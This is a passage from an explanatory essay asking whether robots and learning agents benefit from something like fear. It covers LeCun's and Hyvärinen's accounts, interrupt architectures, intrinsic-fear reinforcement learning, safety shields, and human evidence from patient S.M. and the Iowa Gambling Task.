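LeCun suggests, somewhat speculatively by his own account, that pain and hunger may come from brain structures that work like the intrinsic cost, and that fear and elation may come from structures that anticipate outcomes, as the critic does. He concludes that agents of this type will "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions".

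This follows if anything that fills fear's narrow role counts as fear, but the word "inevitably" then adds little, since the design includes a critic from the start. LeCun includes the critic to save computation. It anticipates long-term outcomes so that the agent doesn't have to run its world model all the way to the end. An agent with enough computing power to simulate everything might not need a critic.

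The simplest critic also seems a poor candidate for fear, because training on squared error pushes its prediction towards the average, which doesn't show how bad the worst case is. LeCun allows for critics that predict a range of outcomes with their probabilities, and for agents that minimise a combination of average cost and variance, which measures how widely the costs spread.

A machine can evidently be irrational about danger without having anything like fear. Suppose a robot scores the risk of each route by adding the variance of the possible damage to the average. A route that causes either 0 or 10 units of damage with equal probability has an average of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 30. A route that always causes 10 units scores only 10. The robot would choose the second route, although the first can never cause more damage. This scoring method breaks an axiom that Majumdar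 and Pavone propose for any sensible measure of risk, and that CVaR satisfies.

### Hyvärinen on threat and fear

*Painful intelligence* (Hyvärinen, 2022), a book that uses the theory of AI to explain human suffering, starts from the range of outcomes that a simple critic discards. In its examples, an agent can take five pieces of chocolate for certain, or toss a coin for ten pieces or none. A third option gives it a 50% chance of 11 pieces, a 49% chance of nothing and a 1% chance of losing 50. All three options average five pieces, so an agent that goes by the average is indifferent between them. Their averages over the worst 5% of outcomes (CVaR at 5%) are 5, 0 and −10.

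Only the option with the penalty could contain what Hyvärinen calls a threat. His chapter *Threat as anticipation of possible frustration* defines a threat as a prediction of a sufficiently probable and large reward loss, meaning a shortfall from what the agent expects. The definition covers all future reward, so threats to money count as well as threats to the body. At the underpass, the robot expects 4.9, and a flood would leave it 504.9 short. Whether this is a threat depends on whether 1% is probable enough, and the definition doesn't set a minimum probability.

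Hyvärinen adds that the bad outcome must be avoidable. If it is certain, he thinks the feeling is closer to resignation. CVaR does not reflect this distinction, and a certain flood would still score −500.

He then imagines a highly intelligent thermostat that reads a weather forecast and learns that tomorrow night will be too cold for its heating system. According to Hyvärinen, the perceived threat produces fear, and the thermostat suffers "at least in the computational sense" long before the room gets cold. The example fits his definition awkwardly, because a thermostat that can do nothing about the cold seems to have reason only for resignation.

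It is also hard to reconcile with Hyvärinen's later chapter, *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, in which he considers what fear adds to the calculation that detected the threat. He says a frightened person forgets what they were doing, concentrates on the cause of the fear, looks for a way out and runs. He therefore distinguishes fear from "mere detection of threat", which may or may not set off this response, depending on how important and urgent the threat is. By that standard, the thermostat has detected a threat, but nothing in the story suggests that it has fear.

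LeCun and Hyvärinen could agree about how every part of a machine works and still disagree about whether it has fear. Hyvärinen would count what LeCun calls the equivalent of fear as threat detection at most, and the simplest critic doesn't even detect threats. Hyvärinen's distinction between detecting a threat and fearing it fits the animal evidence better, since rats can learn to avoid a harmful flavour without showing fear of it.

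### What a forecast leaves out

With a forecast and a decision rule, the robot can detect danger and weigh it against the value of delivering the parcel on time. With a critic, it can also learn from harm. But a forecast doesn't interrupt the robot during another task, because it can affect the robot only when the robot is evaluating its route. It also doesn't direct the robot's attention, charge the brakes or keep the robot alert for the next few streets.

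The configurator, a module in LeCun's design, could do some of this. It adjusts perception, attention and the weights in the cost module to suit the task, so it would handle most of the jobs that separate fear's broad role from its narrow one. However, LeCun doesn't connect it with fear, and he specifies it less fully than the other modules, describing it as the most mysterious element of the proposal.

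A defender of calculation can reply that these jobs are further choices for the robot to evaluate. For example, the robot can justify looking more closely without an alarm. If it could measure the water's depth exactly, it would use the underpass 99% of the time and the detour otherwise, for an average of 9.94. Its best average without the measurement is 4.9, so the measurement is worth up to 5.04 to a risk-neutral robot. It is worth up to 4.8 to the CVaR robot. Once they know the depth, both robots choose the same route, so their disagreement about risk no longer matters.

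The weakness of this reply is that it requires so much calculation. LeCun points out that if each step has k possible outcomes, the number of possible futures over t steps grows as kᵗ. With three possibilities at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion. An agent can ignore most of them, but deciding which ones to ignore also takes time. Hyvärinen allows that an agent with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power might not need emotions. The delivery robot has neither, and the water may rise while it is deciding whether to look.

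## Learned alarms and interrupted plans

Suppose the delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres a second and needs two seconds to compare its routes. It will cover three metres before it has an answer, which may take it off the dry ramp and into the water. It could stop first and compare routes afterwards, but then something other than the comparison has to trigger the stop.

The robot may also lack the experience to plan well, and practice is a dangerous way to get it. If each crossing has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 300 crossings is about 5%. A robot that survived would have no floods in its records, which would make the underpass look safe when it isn't.

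An agent with little time to react has reason to use a quick signal that can interrupt its plans, and one with little data has reason to keep a lasting record of rare disasters, preferably drawn from the experience of others. Animal fear provides both the signal and the record, but a machine could have one without the other.

### The case for an interrupt

In 1967 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, considered a system that has many needs but can work on only one thing at a time. If nothing urgent ever happened, the system could handle its goals one after another. But a need can become urgent while the system is busy with something else, as when a predator appears. Simon concluded that the system needs a part that keeps watching its surroundings during other work and can suspend that work when necessary. He identified this kind of interruption with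 emotion.

*A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) starts from two facts that Simon also relied on: people have several independent motives, with no top-level goal from which all the others derive, and they have limited resources for dealing with them. The delivery robot has only one goal, to collect reward, but it still needs to respond in time. Rising water sets a deadline whether the robot values staying dry for its own sake or only because a flooded motor can't deliver parcels.

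Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, apply this sort of reasoning to machines. They describe emotions as processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. A real or imagined violation of one motive can disturb the processes that serve other motives. A robot planning a delivery might hear rushing water, acquire a motive to stay dry, and then keep turning its attention back to the water instead of finishing the plan.

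Sloman later presented the key idea as a point about designing agents with limited resources, many changing motives and largely unpredictable surroundings. He credited Simon with an earlier version. In Sloman's fuller account, a filter protects the agent's attention, and a motive with high "insistence" tends to get through. He thinks this may explain why people partly lose control when they are emotional.

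Simon's argument shows that an agent needs interrupts, but not that it needs fear. A laptop interrupts its work when someone presses a key, and nobody thinks it is frightened. Sloman and Croucher's argument, if it succeeds, shows that robots with a certain kind of architecture would have emotional disturbances even if no engineer added them. But it applies only to those robots, and it covers emotions in general. It would apply equally to a robot that dropped its plan because a better job came up and to one that did so because of a flood.

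A faster computer weakens Simon's argument if the amount of planning stays the same. A robot that redid its whole comparison every hundredth of a second would move only 1.5 centimetres between comparisons, so it would hardly need a separate watcher. But designers may use the extra speed for longer plans, and with three possible outcomes at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can plan only about six steps further ahead.

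Sloman and Croucher's argument is a little harder to escape because a faster computer wouldn't remove all of the robot's limits. The robot has one set of wheels, so it can't enter the underpass and wait on the ramp at the same time. Its motives would still conflict, though an agent fast enough to settle each conflict as it arose might never be disturbed by one.

An interrupt can also save computation. The engineering firm Roke says its STARTLE system imitates the conditioned fear response of mammals. According to GMA Network, a Philippine broadcaster, a neural network checks a robotic vehicle's sensor data for anything abnormal, such as a pothole, and the system runs computationally demanding algorithms to assess the threat only after it detects something. This is close to Simon's proposal. Unlike Fanselow's frightened rat, which reacts without deliberating, STARTLE responds to an alarm with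 further analysis.

### Fast and slow routes in the brain

The best-known biological model for such an alarm comes from LeDoux, who proposed that information about a threat reaches the amygdala by two routes. The "low road" runs there directly from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses. The "high road" passes through the cortex first, so it is slower but identifies the stimulus more accurately. A hiker who sees a thin curved shape on the path may therefore jump back before working out whether it is a snake or a stick.

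In the original experiments, rats with damage to the part of the cortex that processes sound could still learn to fear a tone that came before a shock, but rats with damage to the corresponding part of the thalamus could not. The short route is therefore enough for a rat to learn to fear a simple tone. That doesn't show that it carries most threat signals in humans, who rely heavily on sight and often respond to things that are harder to recognise.

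In 2010 the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs argued that the two-road picture fits human vision poorly. The cortex has fast routes of its own, so a quick response needn't have bypassed it. On their account, the amygdala works with many areas of the cortex to judge how much something matters to the person.

This dispute matters to anyone who cites the brain as proof that a good threat detector must bypass slower processing. It matters less to an engineer, who can measure how long a robot's processing takes and add a rough, fast route if the robot needs one.

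### A robot with a low road

*Do robots experience fear?*, a short item in the trade publication Government Technology, reported that a robot with a fear response took a smoother and safer path than robots without one. The item was based on *A Neuro-Inspired Control Architecture to Enhance Robot Self-Preservation and Adaptation* (Usai and Rizzo, 2025), whose controller imitates only the low road.

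Each of the controller's three parts stands in for a part of the brain. A filter for incoming data represents the thalamus, a reinforcement learning agent represents the amygdala, and a model predictive controller represents the connection between the brainstem and the cerebellum. Like LeCun's agent, the model predictive controller carries out only the start of each plan before it plans again, and it keeps within set constraints. According to Politecnico di Torino's *Robots that learn to fear for better risk assessment* (2025), the learning agent uses raw data from the surroundings to change the robot's priorities as it moves. It therefore changes the planner's goals without taking over the planning.

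Usai and Rizzo compared this design with a standard model predictive controller and with an artificial potential field, a method that steers as if the goal attracted the robot and obstacles repelled it. They report that in simulations with still and moving obstacles that posed different levels of risk, their controller adapted and generalised better and was more computationally efficient. In one scenario with several kinds of moving hazard, according to Politecnico di Torino, their robot kept about 3.1 metres from dangerous objects, while the two conventional robots came as close as 30 and 80 centimetres.

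The distance alone is weak evidence for the value of fear, since an engineer could tell a conventional controller to stay three metres away from everything. That robot might then be unable to get through a doorway. The learned part would look more useful if it kept the robot well away from dangerous objects but still let it pass close to harmless ones. The fairest comparison would be with a standard controller that receives the same information about risk and leaves more room around the more dangerous objects.

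Usai says the low-road approach is very reactive and best suited to quick, short-term decisions. The team is working on a counterpart to the high road.

### Intrinsic fear

A quick alarm is of little use if the agent has forgotten what is dangerous. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2016) showed that a common type of learning agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), does forget. A DQN uses a neural network to predict the value of each available action, and trains it on a store of past experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, examples of the catastrophe become rare in the store or drop out of it. The network's predictions then drift, and the agent repeats its mistake.

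A larger penalty doesn't prevent this forgetting, because the agent discards the penalty along with the stored experience. Lipton and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember not to hit them.

They demonstrate the problem with a game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands at a position between 0 and 1 on a hill that slopes up to the right, and earns a reward equal to that position on every turn. Each move takes the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise, and going past either end is fatal. The player can solve the game by moving right when below a certain height and left when above it. The DQN quickly learns to play well, but with further training it ends up always moving right and falls off.

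Their remedy adds a second network, the fear model, and works as follows:

1. The designer specifies which states count as catastrophes. The agent only has to recognise one after it has happened.
2. After a catastrophe, the last few states before it go into a "danger buffer", and the earlier states of that attempt go into a "safe buffer". The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius.
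3. The fear model trains on equal numbers of examples from both buffers. For any state s, it produces a number F(s) between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that a catastrophe will follow within the fear radius.
4. When the DQN updates its prediction for an action, it aims at a target that includes a penalty for danger:

target = reward + value of the best next action − λ × F(next state)

The fear factor λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty, and the designer raises it gradually from zero. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40 and the reward for a turn was at most 1. Moving into a state with an F of 0.1 therefore reduced the reward by 4, the most the player could earn in four turns at the top of the hill. Since catastrophes are infrequent, the danger buffer can keep them all, so the fear model's training continues to include them.

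The method uses F only during training. When the agent acts, it takes the action with the highest predicted value, apart from occasional random moves. "Intrinsic fear" therefore reproduces fear's role in learning from harm but not its role in interrupting plans. F also tends to overstate rare dangers. If only 1% of the states an agent visits are dangerous, and F is trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of about 1%, an error that a designer can correct.

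On Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also tested a standard task called Cart-Pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They first used a short fear radius, and some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model registered danger only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave outputs between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent was also penalized for mildly dangerous states. A radius of 20 gave the agent more time to correct its course.

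They also tried training the DQN more often on remembered catastrophes, without a fear model. This didn't help, which suggests the agent benefited from a warning zone around the catastrophe, not only from remembering the catastrophe.

Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than ordinary DQNs on three Atari games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids they also died less often. In Seaquest they died about as often as the ordinary DQNs, and Lipton and colleagues suggest that they may have been trading lives for points. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN scored no points over a few thousand attempts, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. The Freeway result is evidence that fear can speed up learning, which is a different benefit from remembering danger.

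The paper also proves a limit on how much reward the penalty can cost. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best way of behaving in the original task enters the danger zone with probability at most ε (epsilon). An agent that behaves in the best way for the altered rewards then satisfies

loss of average reward ≤ λε.

If λ is 40 and ε is 0.1%, the loss is at most 0.04. But if ε is 2.5%, the limit is 1, the whole range of the reward, so the theorem guarantees nothing. One of the paper's examples is a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave, but cuts the customer if it goes slightly closer than the best shave. The best barber would spend much of its time in the danger zone, so the guarantee would be of little use.

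A second theorem covers a fear model trained on a limited number of examples. The loss caused by the model's mistakes grows with λ and with the model's complexity, and shrinks with more examples. Neither theorem sets an upper limit on the number of catastrophes. Both also concern agents that find the best behaviour for the rewards they receive, whereas the DQN found good behaviour but didn't keep to it.

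Robots with something called fear existed before Lipton and colleagues' work. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, covers a real robot that had fewer harmful interactions than the same sort of robot without fear. Lipton and colleagues contributed the method of training a separate danger classifier and feeding its output back as a penalty.

Later researchers mostly moved learned fear from games to vehicles. NTU's *'Fearful' self-driving cars are safer on the road* (2024) describes a driving model from Singapore that accounts for uncertainty as well as expected harm. In *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*, Hu, Mo and colleagues combine fear with curiosity because an agent that only avoids danger may explore too little to learn its task. *Brain-SAD* (2026) uses fear as an adjustable constraint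 on a self-driving controller.

### Learning about death without dying

An agent with intrinsic fear has to fail before it can learn what to fear, because its danger buffer is empty until the first catastrophe. Such a failure is acceptable in a video game but not in a flooded street. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to give an agent examples of danger in advance. They modelled the reward on the early development of the amygdala, when young animals adopt their parents' fears without checking them.

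The test was a simulated street called Sidewalk. The agent has up to 150 steps to reach a goal, and gets more reward the sooner it arrives. Stepping into the road ends the attempt but carries no penalty, so the agent gets the same reward as if it had wandered about until time ran out. An ordinary learner therefore gets no signal to stay out of the road.

The researchers recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent took three actions towards the road, and 38 in which it took three actions in other directions. They trained a memory network to tell these apart. The network turns the agent's three most recent views into a list of numbers and compares this with the lists in its memory, using cosine similarity:

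similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b).

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, whatever their magnitudes. The network uses these comparisons to estimate the probability that the agent is repeating one of the dangerous approaches, and the agent receives a penalty proportional to that probability. Three views are better than one because a single view of a road doesn't show whether the agent is walking towards it or past it.

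A threshold determines how closely the agent's behaviour must match the examples before the penalty applies. A loose resemblance is enough at 0.25, while a threshold of 0.95 requires a near copy. Sanchez and colleagues ran each version five times, with 1,000 attempts per run.

| Agent | Average length of attempt (steps, maximum 150) | Average task reward | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 | 0 | 0 |
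| Fear of single views | 60.8 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

The agents almost never reached the goal, so the length of an attempt mostly measures how long they stayed out of the road. With the two lower thresholds, they lasted longer than the agent without fear. This supports the claim that an agent can learn some avoidance from a few dozen examples of a death it gets no feedback from. The paper's further claim that the agent can "solve" such environments has much weaker support. Agents that learned from a known good policy earned an average reward of 0.769, compared with 0.001 at best here.

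A danger signal that is always on can make an agent less safe. The agent that feared single views did worst, dying about twice as fast as the agent with no fear. Because its alarm was always on, every step brought a penalty, and ending the attempt stopped the penalties. The delivery robot with a closed bridge ahead of it had the same incentive to risk destruction.

Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold with generalised anxiety disorder. They cite research suggesting that patients store irrelevant features of a threat along with the relevant ones, and so come to see danger in too many things. In one run at 0.25, the agent moved to a spot where the penalty was zero and avoided anything that resembled the road. It survived, but it did not learn to use the sidewalk safely.

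The comparison captures only one feature of the disorder. People with generalised anxiety worry about many parts of their lives, while this agent can become afraid in only one way. The results also don't change steadily from timid to reckless. Attempts lasted longest at a threshold of 0.60, although the paper in places describes the lowest threshold, 0.25, as the safest. The difference between those two is within the spread of the results. At 0.95, attempts were shorter than with no fear.

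Rats show the trade-off more clearly. The University of Washington's *Neuroscience of instinct* (2010) describes experiments in which hungry rats had to collect food near a snapping robot. Rats with damage to the amygdala ran straight to the food and barely flinched when the robot lunged. Rats given a drug to increase amygdala activity wouldn't leave for the food even when it was a safe distance from the robot. Both groups responded badly, but outside the laboratory only the first would probably have died on its first trip.

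### What a constraint could do instead

Engineers who want a safe agent don't have to give it an alarm. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent collects as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost under a limit:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d.

A common way to train such an agent is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and raise the multiple whenever the average cost exceeds d. This resembles intrinsic fear with a λ that adjusts automatically. Since the limit applies to an average, it doesn't rule out any particular accident. Suppose driving into deep water has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.005 per trip. A robot may then take an underpass with a 1% chance of deep water on half of its trips, even though the water could destroy it on any of them.

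Shielding is stricter because a shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks any that could, according to the shield's model, lead to a forbidden state. With a rule against entering water of unknown depth, a shield could have kept the San Antonio car out of the flood. The same rule would also stop a car at every puddle whose depth it couldn't measure. A shield also depends on the accuracy of its model. If wet brakes double the stopping distance, the shield will allow dangerous speeds until someone updates the model.

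In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) propose a method that limits safety violations throughout learning, including the early stages when an agent knows least. They note that enforcing safety during training can severely restrict exploration. Hard constraints can therefore make an agent overcautious even if it has nothing like fear.

A shield provides the kind of interruption Simon argued for, since it keeps checking while the agent pursues its plan and can stop the plan at any moment. His argument therefore supports shields as much as fear. But a shield, like an automatic emergency brake, blocks one action without changing the agent.

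The agent in Adventure Seeker doesn't need an alarm if the designer knows where the edge is, because a rule against going above a certain height would be enough. The case for intrinsic fear is stronger where nobody can write the rule but the agent can detect afterwards that something went wrong. A better planner might not help there, since a planner that learns its own model of the world could forget the cliff just as the DQN did. The experiments support keeping a protected record of disasters and a warning zone around them. An engineer could use that record, or Sanchez and colleagues' 38 dangerous examples, to block actions instead of penalising them.

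An agent can get some of the benefits of caution without a separate alarm. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration* (2025), a simulated mobile robot that gave weight to bad outcomes reached its goal more often than risk-neutral robots and collided less. In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) trained a single policy whose behavior can be adjusted from cautious to risk-neutral, using measures such as CVaR. That gives a designer much the same control as Sanchez and colleagues' threshold. But these methods were tested against risk-neutral agents, so the results don't show whether the methods would outperform a learned alarm with the same data and computing power.

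It isn't always clear what would make an alarm separate. Herrera and Moffat, in *Fear*, simulated a small prey robot whose sensors gave similar readings for a wall, a safe target and a predator. The robot could tell them apart only by how the readings changed, because a chasing predator stays in range while the other objects come and go. They therefore gave the robot's neural network an extra input that builds up during a chase:

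new alarm = 0.6 × (old alarm + current reading × previous reading / 2).

If a sensor stays at its maximum reading of 1, the alarm climbs towards 0.75. Once the sensor's signal stops, the alarm weakens by 40% at each step. Herrera and Moffat accept that a unit inside the network could have evolved to do the same job, but say this would not change whether the robot's reaction was emotional.

Unlike a shield, this alarm outlasts the event that set it off, which can be useful when dangers come in clusters. A robot that finds one underpass flooded should expect the next to be flooded too, because the same rain fell on both. If it has time, it can revise its forecast for every street on its map. Otherwise, a slowly fading alarm could keep it cautious for the next few streets, though it would also be cautious on streets that the rain missed.

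## What people with little fear can and cannot do

Brain damage sometimes removes most of a person's fear, much as an engineer might switch off a robot's alarm to see how the robot copes. If such a person still avoided danger, that would show that people can judge risk without fearing it. But they might describe a danger and walk into it anyway, which would suggest that people's judgment of risk doesn't change their behaviour without fear.

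### Patient S.M.

The best-known case is S.M., an American woman. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder, damaged her amygdala on both sides of the brain. She scores in the normal range on tests of intelligence, memory, language and perception. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her and described the results in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011).

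S.M. had told researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. But in an exotic pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes, stroked its scales and touched its tongue. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her that they were unsafe and could bite. She also reached for a tarantula, and someone had to stop her. When the researchers asked why she wanted to touch something she knew was dangerous, she said she was curious.

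The researchers then took S.M. to a haunted house at Halloween, where she led a group of five strangers through the dark corridors. The strangers screamed at the hidden monsters. S.M. laughed, tried to talk to them, and startled one by poking it in the head. She rated her fear at 0 throughout, but said she was as excited as she would be on a rollercoaster. Ten clips from frightening films also produced little or no fear, and she asked for the title of one so she could rent it. Other clips made her laugh or shout in disgust.

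Only the pet shop posed any real danger. The monsters were actors, and a film can't hurt its audience, so S.M.'s fear rating of zero was arguably a more accurate response than screaming. The haunted house and the films show that she doesn't fear some harmless things that commonly frighten people. The evidence that she misses real dangers comes from the pet shop and her life outside the study.

She has been held up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, nearly died in an act of domestic violence, and has received explicit death threats. Local police reports support her account. Feinstein and colleagues say that in many of these situations she showed no desperation or urgency, although she was upset and angry about them. They think her difficulty in detecting threats and learning to avoid them very probably contributed to the number of such encounters. But she also lives in a poor area with a lot of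 crime, and a study of one person can't separate the effect of her brain from that of her neighbourhood.

S.M. can talk sensibly about danger. She remarked that most people would find the film clips scary, so she understands what fear is and what tends to cause it. But she has trouble recognising fear in other people's faces and is severely impaired at learning that a signal predicts something unpleasant, as a rat learns that a tone predicts a shock.

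It is therefore unclear which step fails when S.M. doesn't avoid a danger. She may recognize the danger without changing what she does. This fits the pet shop, where the employee had told her about the risk. Or she may often fail to notice that a situation is dangerous, even though she knows in general what dangerous situations are like. Her trouble with looming threats fits this explanation better. She might also have judged, as some snake handlers do, that touching the snake was worth the risk of a bite.

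Feinstein and colleagues favour the explanation that S.M. shows little fear because a connection in her brain is broken. The parts of her cortex that represent the outside world are intact, and so are the circuits in her brainstem and hypothalamus that organise a fear response. In their view, the amygdala normally links the two, so without it the sight of a snake can't set off the response. They conclude that without the amygdala "the evolutionary value of fear is lost".

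### Panic without an amygdala

If this account is right, a threat sensed inside the body might still frighten S.M. The researchers predicted this in 2011. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) describes the test, in which S.M. and two other women with amygdala damage each took one deep breath of a gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, which briefly causes a feeling of suffocation.

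All three panicked. They gasped, their hearts raced, and they tried to tear off their masks. S.M. cried for help and later described her emotion as "Panic mostly, 'cause I didn't know what the hell was going on", according to WGBH's *What makes you feel fear* (2013). Another of the women called it fear. John Wemmie, the study's senior author, had expected the opposite because his earlier work showed that the amygdala in mice detects carbon dioxide directly.

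All three patients with brain damage panicked, but only three of the 12 healthy participants did. The University of Iowa team suggests that an intact amygdala may normally inhibit panic, though this is tentative with so few people. If brain damage had made no difference, the chance that the six people who panicked would include all three patients would be 20/455, or about 4%.

The participants' reactions before the gas arrived are more relevant to risk perception. As they waited, many healthy participants began to sweat and their heart rates rose, whereas the patients showed no fear. S.M. therefore reacts to suffocation once it starts, but she doesn't seem to be afraid of it in advance. In LeCun's design, separate parts handle these two functions. The intrinsic cost responds to present harm, and the critic anticipates future harm. A robot with a working intrinsic cost and no critic would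 likewise respond to water in its motor but not to the ramp leading down to the water's edge.

The amygdala is evidently not the only source of fear. Science News' *Brain holds more than one road to fear* reports that an injected drug could make twins with amygdala damage anxious too. LeDoux told Nature (2013) that plenty of evidence shows the amygdala contributes to threat responses, but very little shows that it generates the conscious experience of fear. The carbon dioxide result supports his second point, since the patients reported panic without a working amygdala.

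Amygdala damage does not always reduce fear. Knowable Magazine's *A social compass in the brain* describes neuroscientist Jack van Honk's work with people in South Africa who have the same disease as S.M. His team expected them to be fearless, but found heightened fear responses and high rates of anxiety. Scans showed that the damage was concentrated in the basolateral part of the amygdala. In rats, this part helps to weigh outcomes, while the central-medial part is more closely tied to freezing and fleeing.

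A 2012 study compared five of these women with 16 others of similar age and intelligence and found that the rest of the amygdala still worked in the five patients, according to NEJM Clinician. The fast alarm may therefore have survived, while the part that adjusts the alarm to the situation did not. But these women were not cautious about everything. In a game where players choose how much money to entrust to a stranger, most people limit their risk, but the women repeatedly invested generous amounts.

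Although the number of patients is small, engineers can learn from this contrast that an alarm and the part that decides when it should sound can fail separately, with opposite results. A robot might drive into a flood if it lost the alarm, or stop at every puddle if it lost only the ability to adjust it.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

S.M.'s case concerns threats that most people would recognise at once. Many risks are less obvious, and people learn about them from repeated good and bad results. Antonio Damasio developed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain why some patients manage such risks badly despite normal intelligence. These patients have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

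A somatic marker is an emotional signal that experience has attached to a predicted outcome. If someone has lost money on a certain kind of investment, for example, the thought of losing feels unpleasant the next time they consider one. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) describes a negative marker as an "alarm bell" and a positive one as an incentive. The person need not be conscious of either marker.

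The signal can involve a real change in the body, such as sweating. The brain can also reproduce the effect of that change without the change itself, which *Unconscious knowledge* calls the "as-if body loop". A machine may therefore not need a body to have such a signal, which would then look much like LeCun's critic.

The Iowa Gambling Task was designed to measure these patients' difficulties with decisions. Players receive $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and try to win as much as they can. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, though players don't know this in advance.

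| Deck | Gain on every card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

The bad decks look good at first. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the order of the cards, and deck B's large penalty is on the ninth card. After eight cards from that deck, a player has had no losses and is $800 ahead. After the ninth, the player is $350 behind.

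In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues compared healthy players with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. They measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating, in the five seconds before each choice. They also stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they knew and how they felt about it.

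Both groups responded after wins and losses. Healthy players also began to respond before choosing from a risky deck, and started to prefer the good decks before they could say which those were. On average, they expressed a hunch around the 50th card and could explain the game around the 80th. The patients never began to respond before choosing, and they kept choosing badly.

Some patients worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them, while some healthy players chose well without ever working it out. Bechara and colleagues concluded that knowing the facts is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good choice. The patients who understood the game are the strongest evidence in this literature that people can judge a risk correctly and fail to act on that judgment.

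### How much the players knew

In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. Bechara and colleagues had asked them to tell all they knew about what was going on in the game. People often leave things out when answering such a broad question, especially things they aren't sure of.

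Maia and McClelland therefore asked 20 students for specifics after the first 20 cards and every ten cards after that. The students rated each deck, chose the one they would keep if they could have only one, and estimated its wins and losses. From those estimates, Maia and McClelland calculated what each student should expect from a deck:

expected result per card = usual win − (losses in ten cards / 10) × average loss.

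Deck B's true figures give an expected result of 100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −25 per card. They also counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid that student best so far. Otherwise, a student could be marked down for choosing deck B during the eight cards when it was ahead.

From the first set of questions on, most students could identify one of their best decks. When students chose well, they nearly always knew enough to explain why. Their answers were more reliable than their choices, perhaps because some were still trying out the other decks or enjoyed taking risks. A second group of 20 answered the original broad questions, and their results matched the significant findings from 1997. Maia and McClelland also point out that the original evidence for good choices before any hunch was not statistically significant.

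This removes much of the reason to think that an unconscious signal guides healthy players before they know anything. We learn less from it about the patients, because Maia and McClelland did not test them. They also did not measure skin conductance.

Bechara and colleagues reply that the hypothesis is about whether an emotional signal is present, and that the player may be fully conscious of the facts. They ask why patients who know which decks are bad don't sweat before choosing them, if sweating is only a result of knowledge. They add that the students Maia and McClelland tested show that knowing the right choice doesn't guarantee making it. But those students presumably had normal emotional signals, so people can fail to act on what they know for other reasons.

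Alternatively, the patients may have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay. The bad decks are ahead early on, so players first learn to prefer them and then have to unlearn that preference. Bechara and colleagues answer that patients do leave a bad deck after a loss, but return to it sooner and more often than healthy players. They cite an analysis by the psychologist Julie Stout, which found that the patients go by the latest result instead of all the results so far. That could explain the poor choices without any missing emotion, since a player who judges deck B only by its last card will usually think well of it.

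Bechara and colleagues also argue that abandoning a choice requires a stop signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. This makes their hypothesis harder to test. If every signal that stops an action counts as emotional, then so does the signal that triggers an emergency brake. Finding that patients lack a stop signal would then no longer favour an emotional explanation over others.

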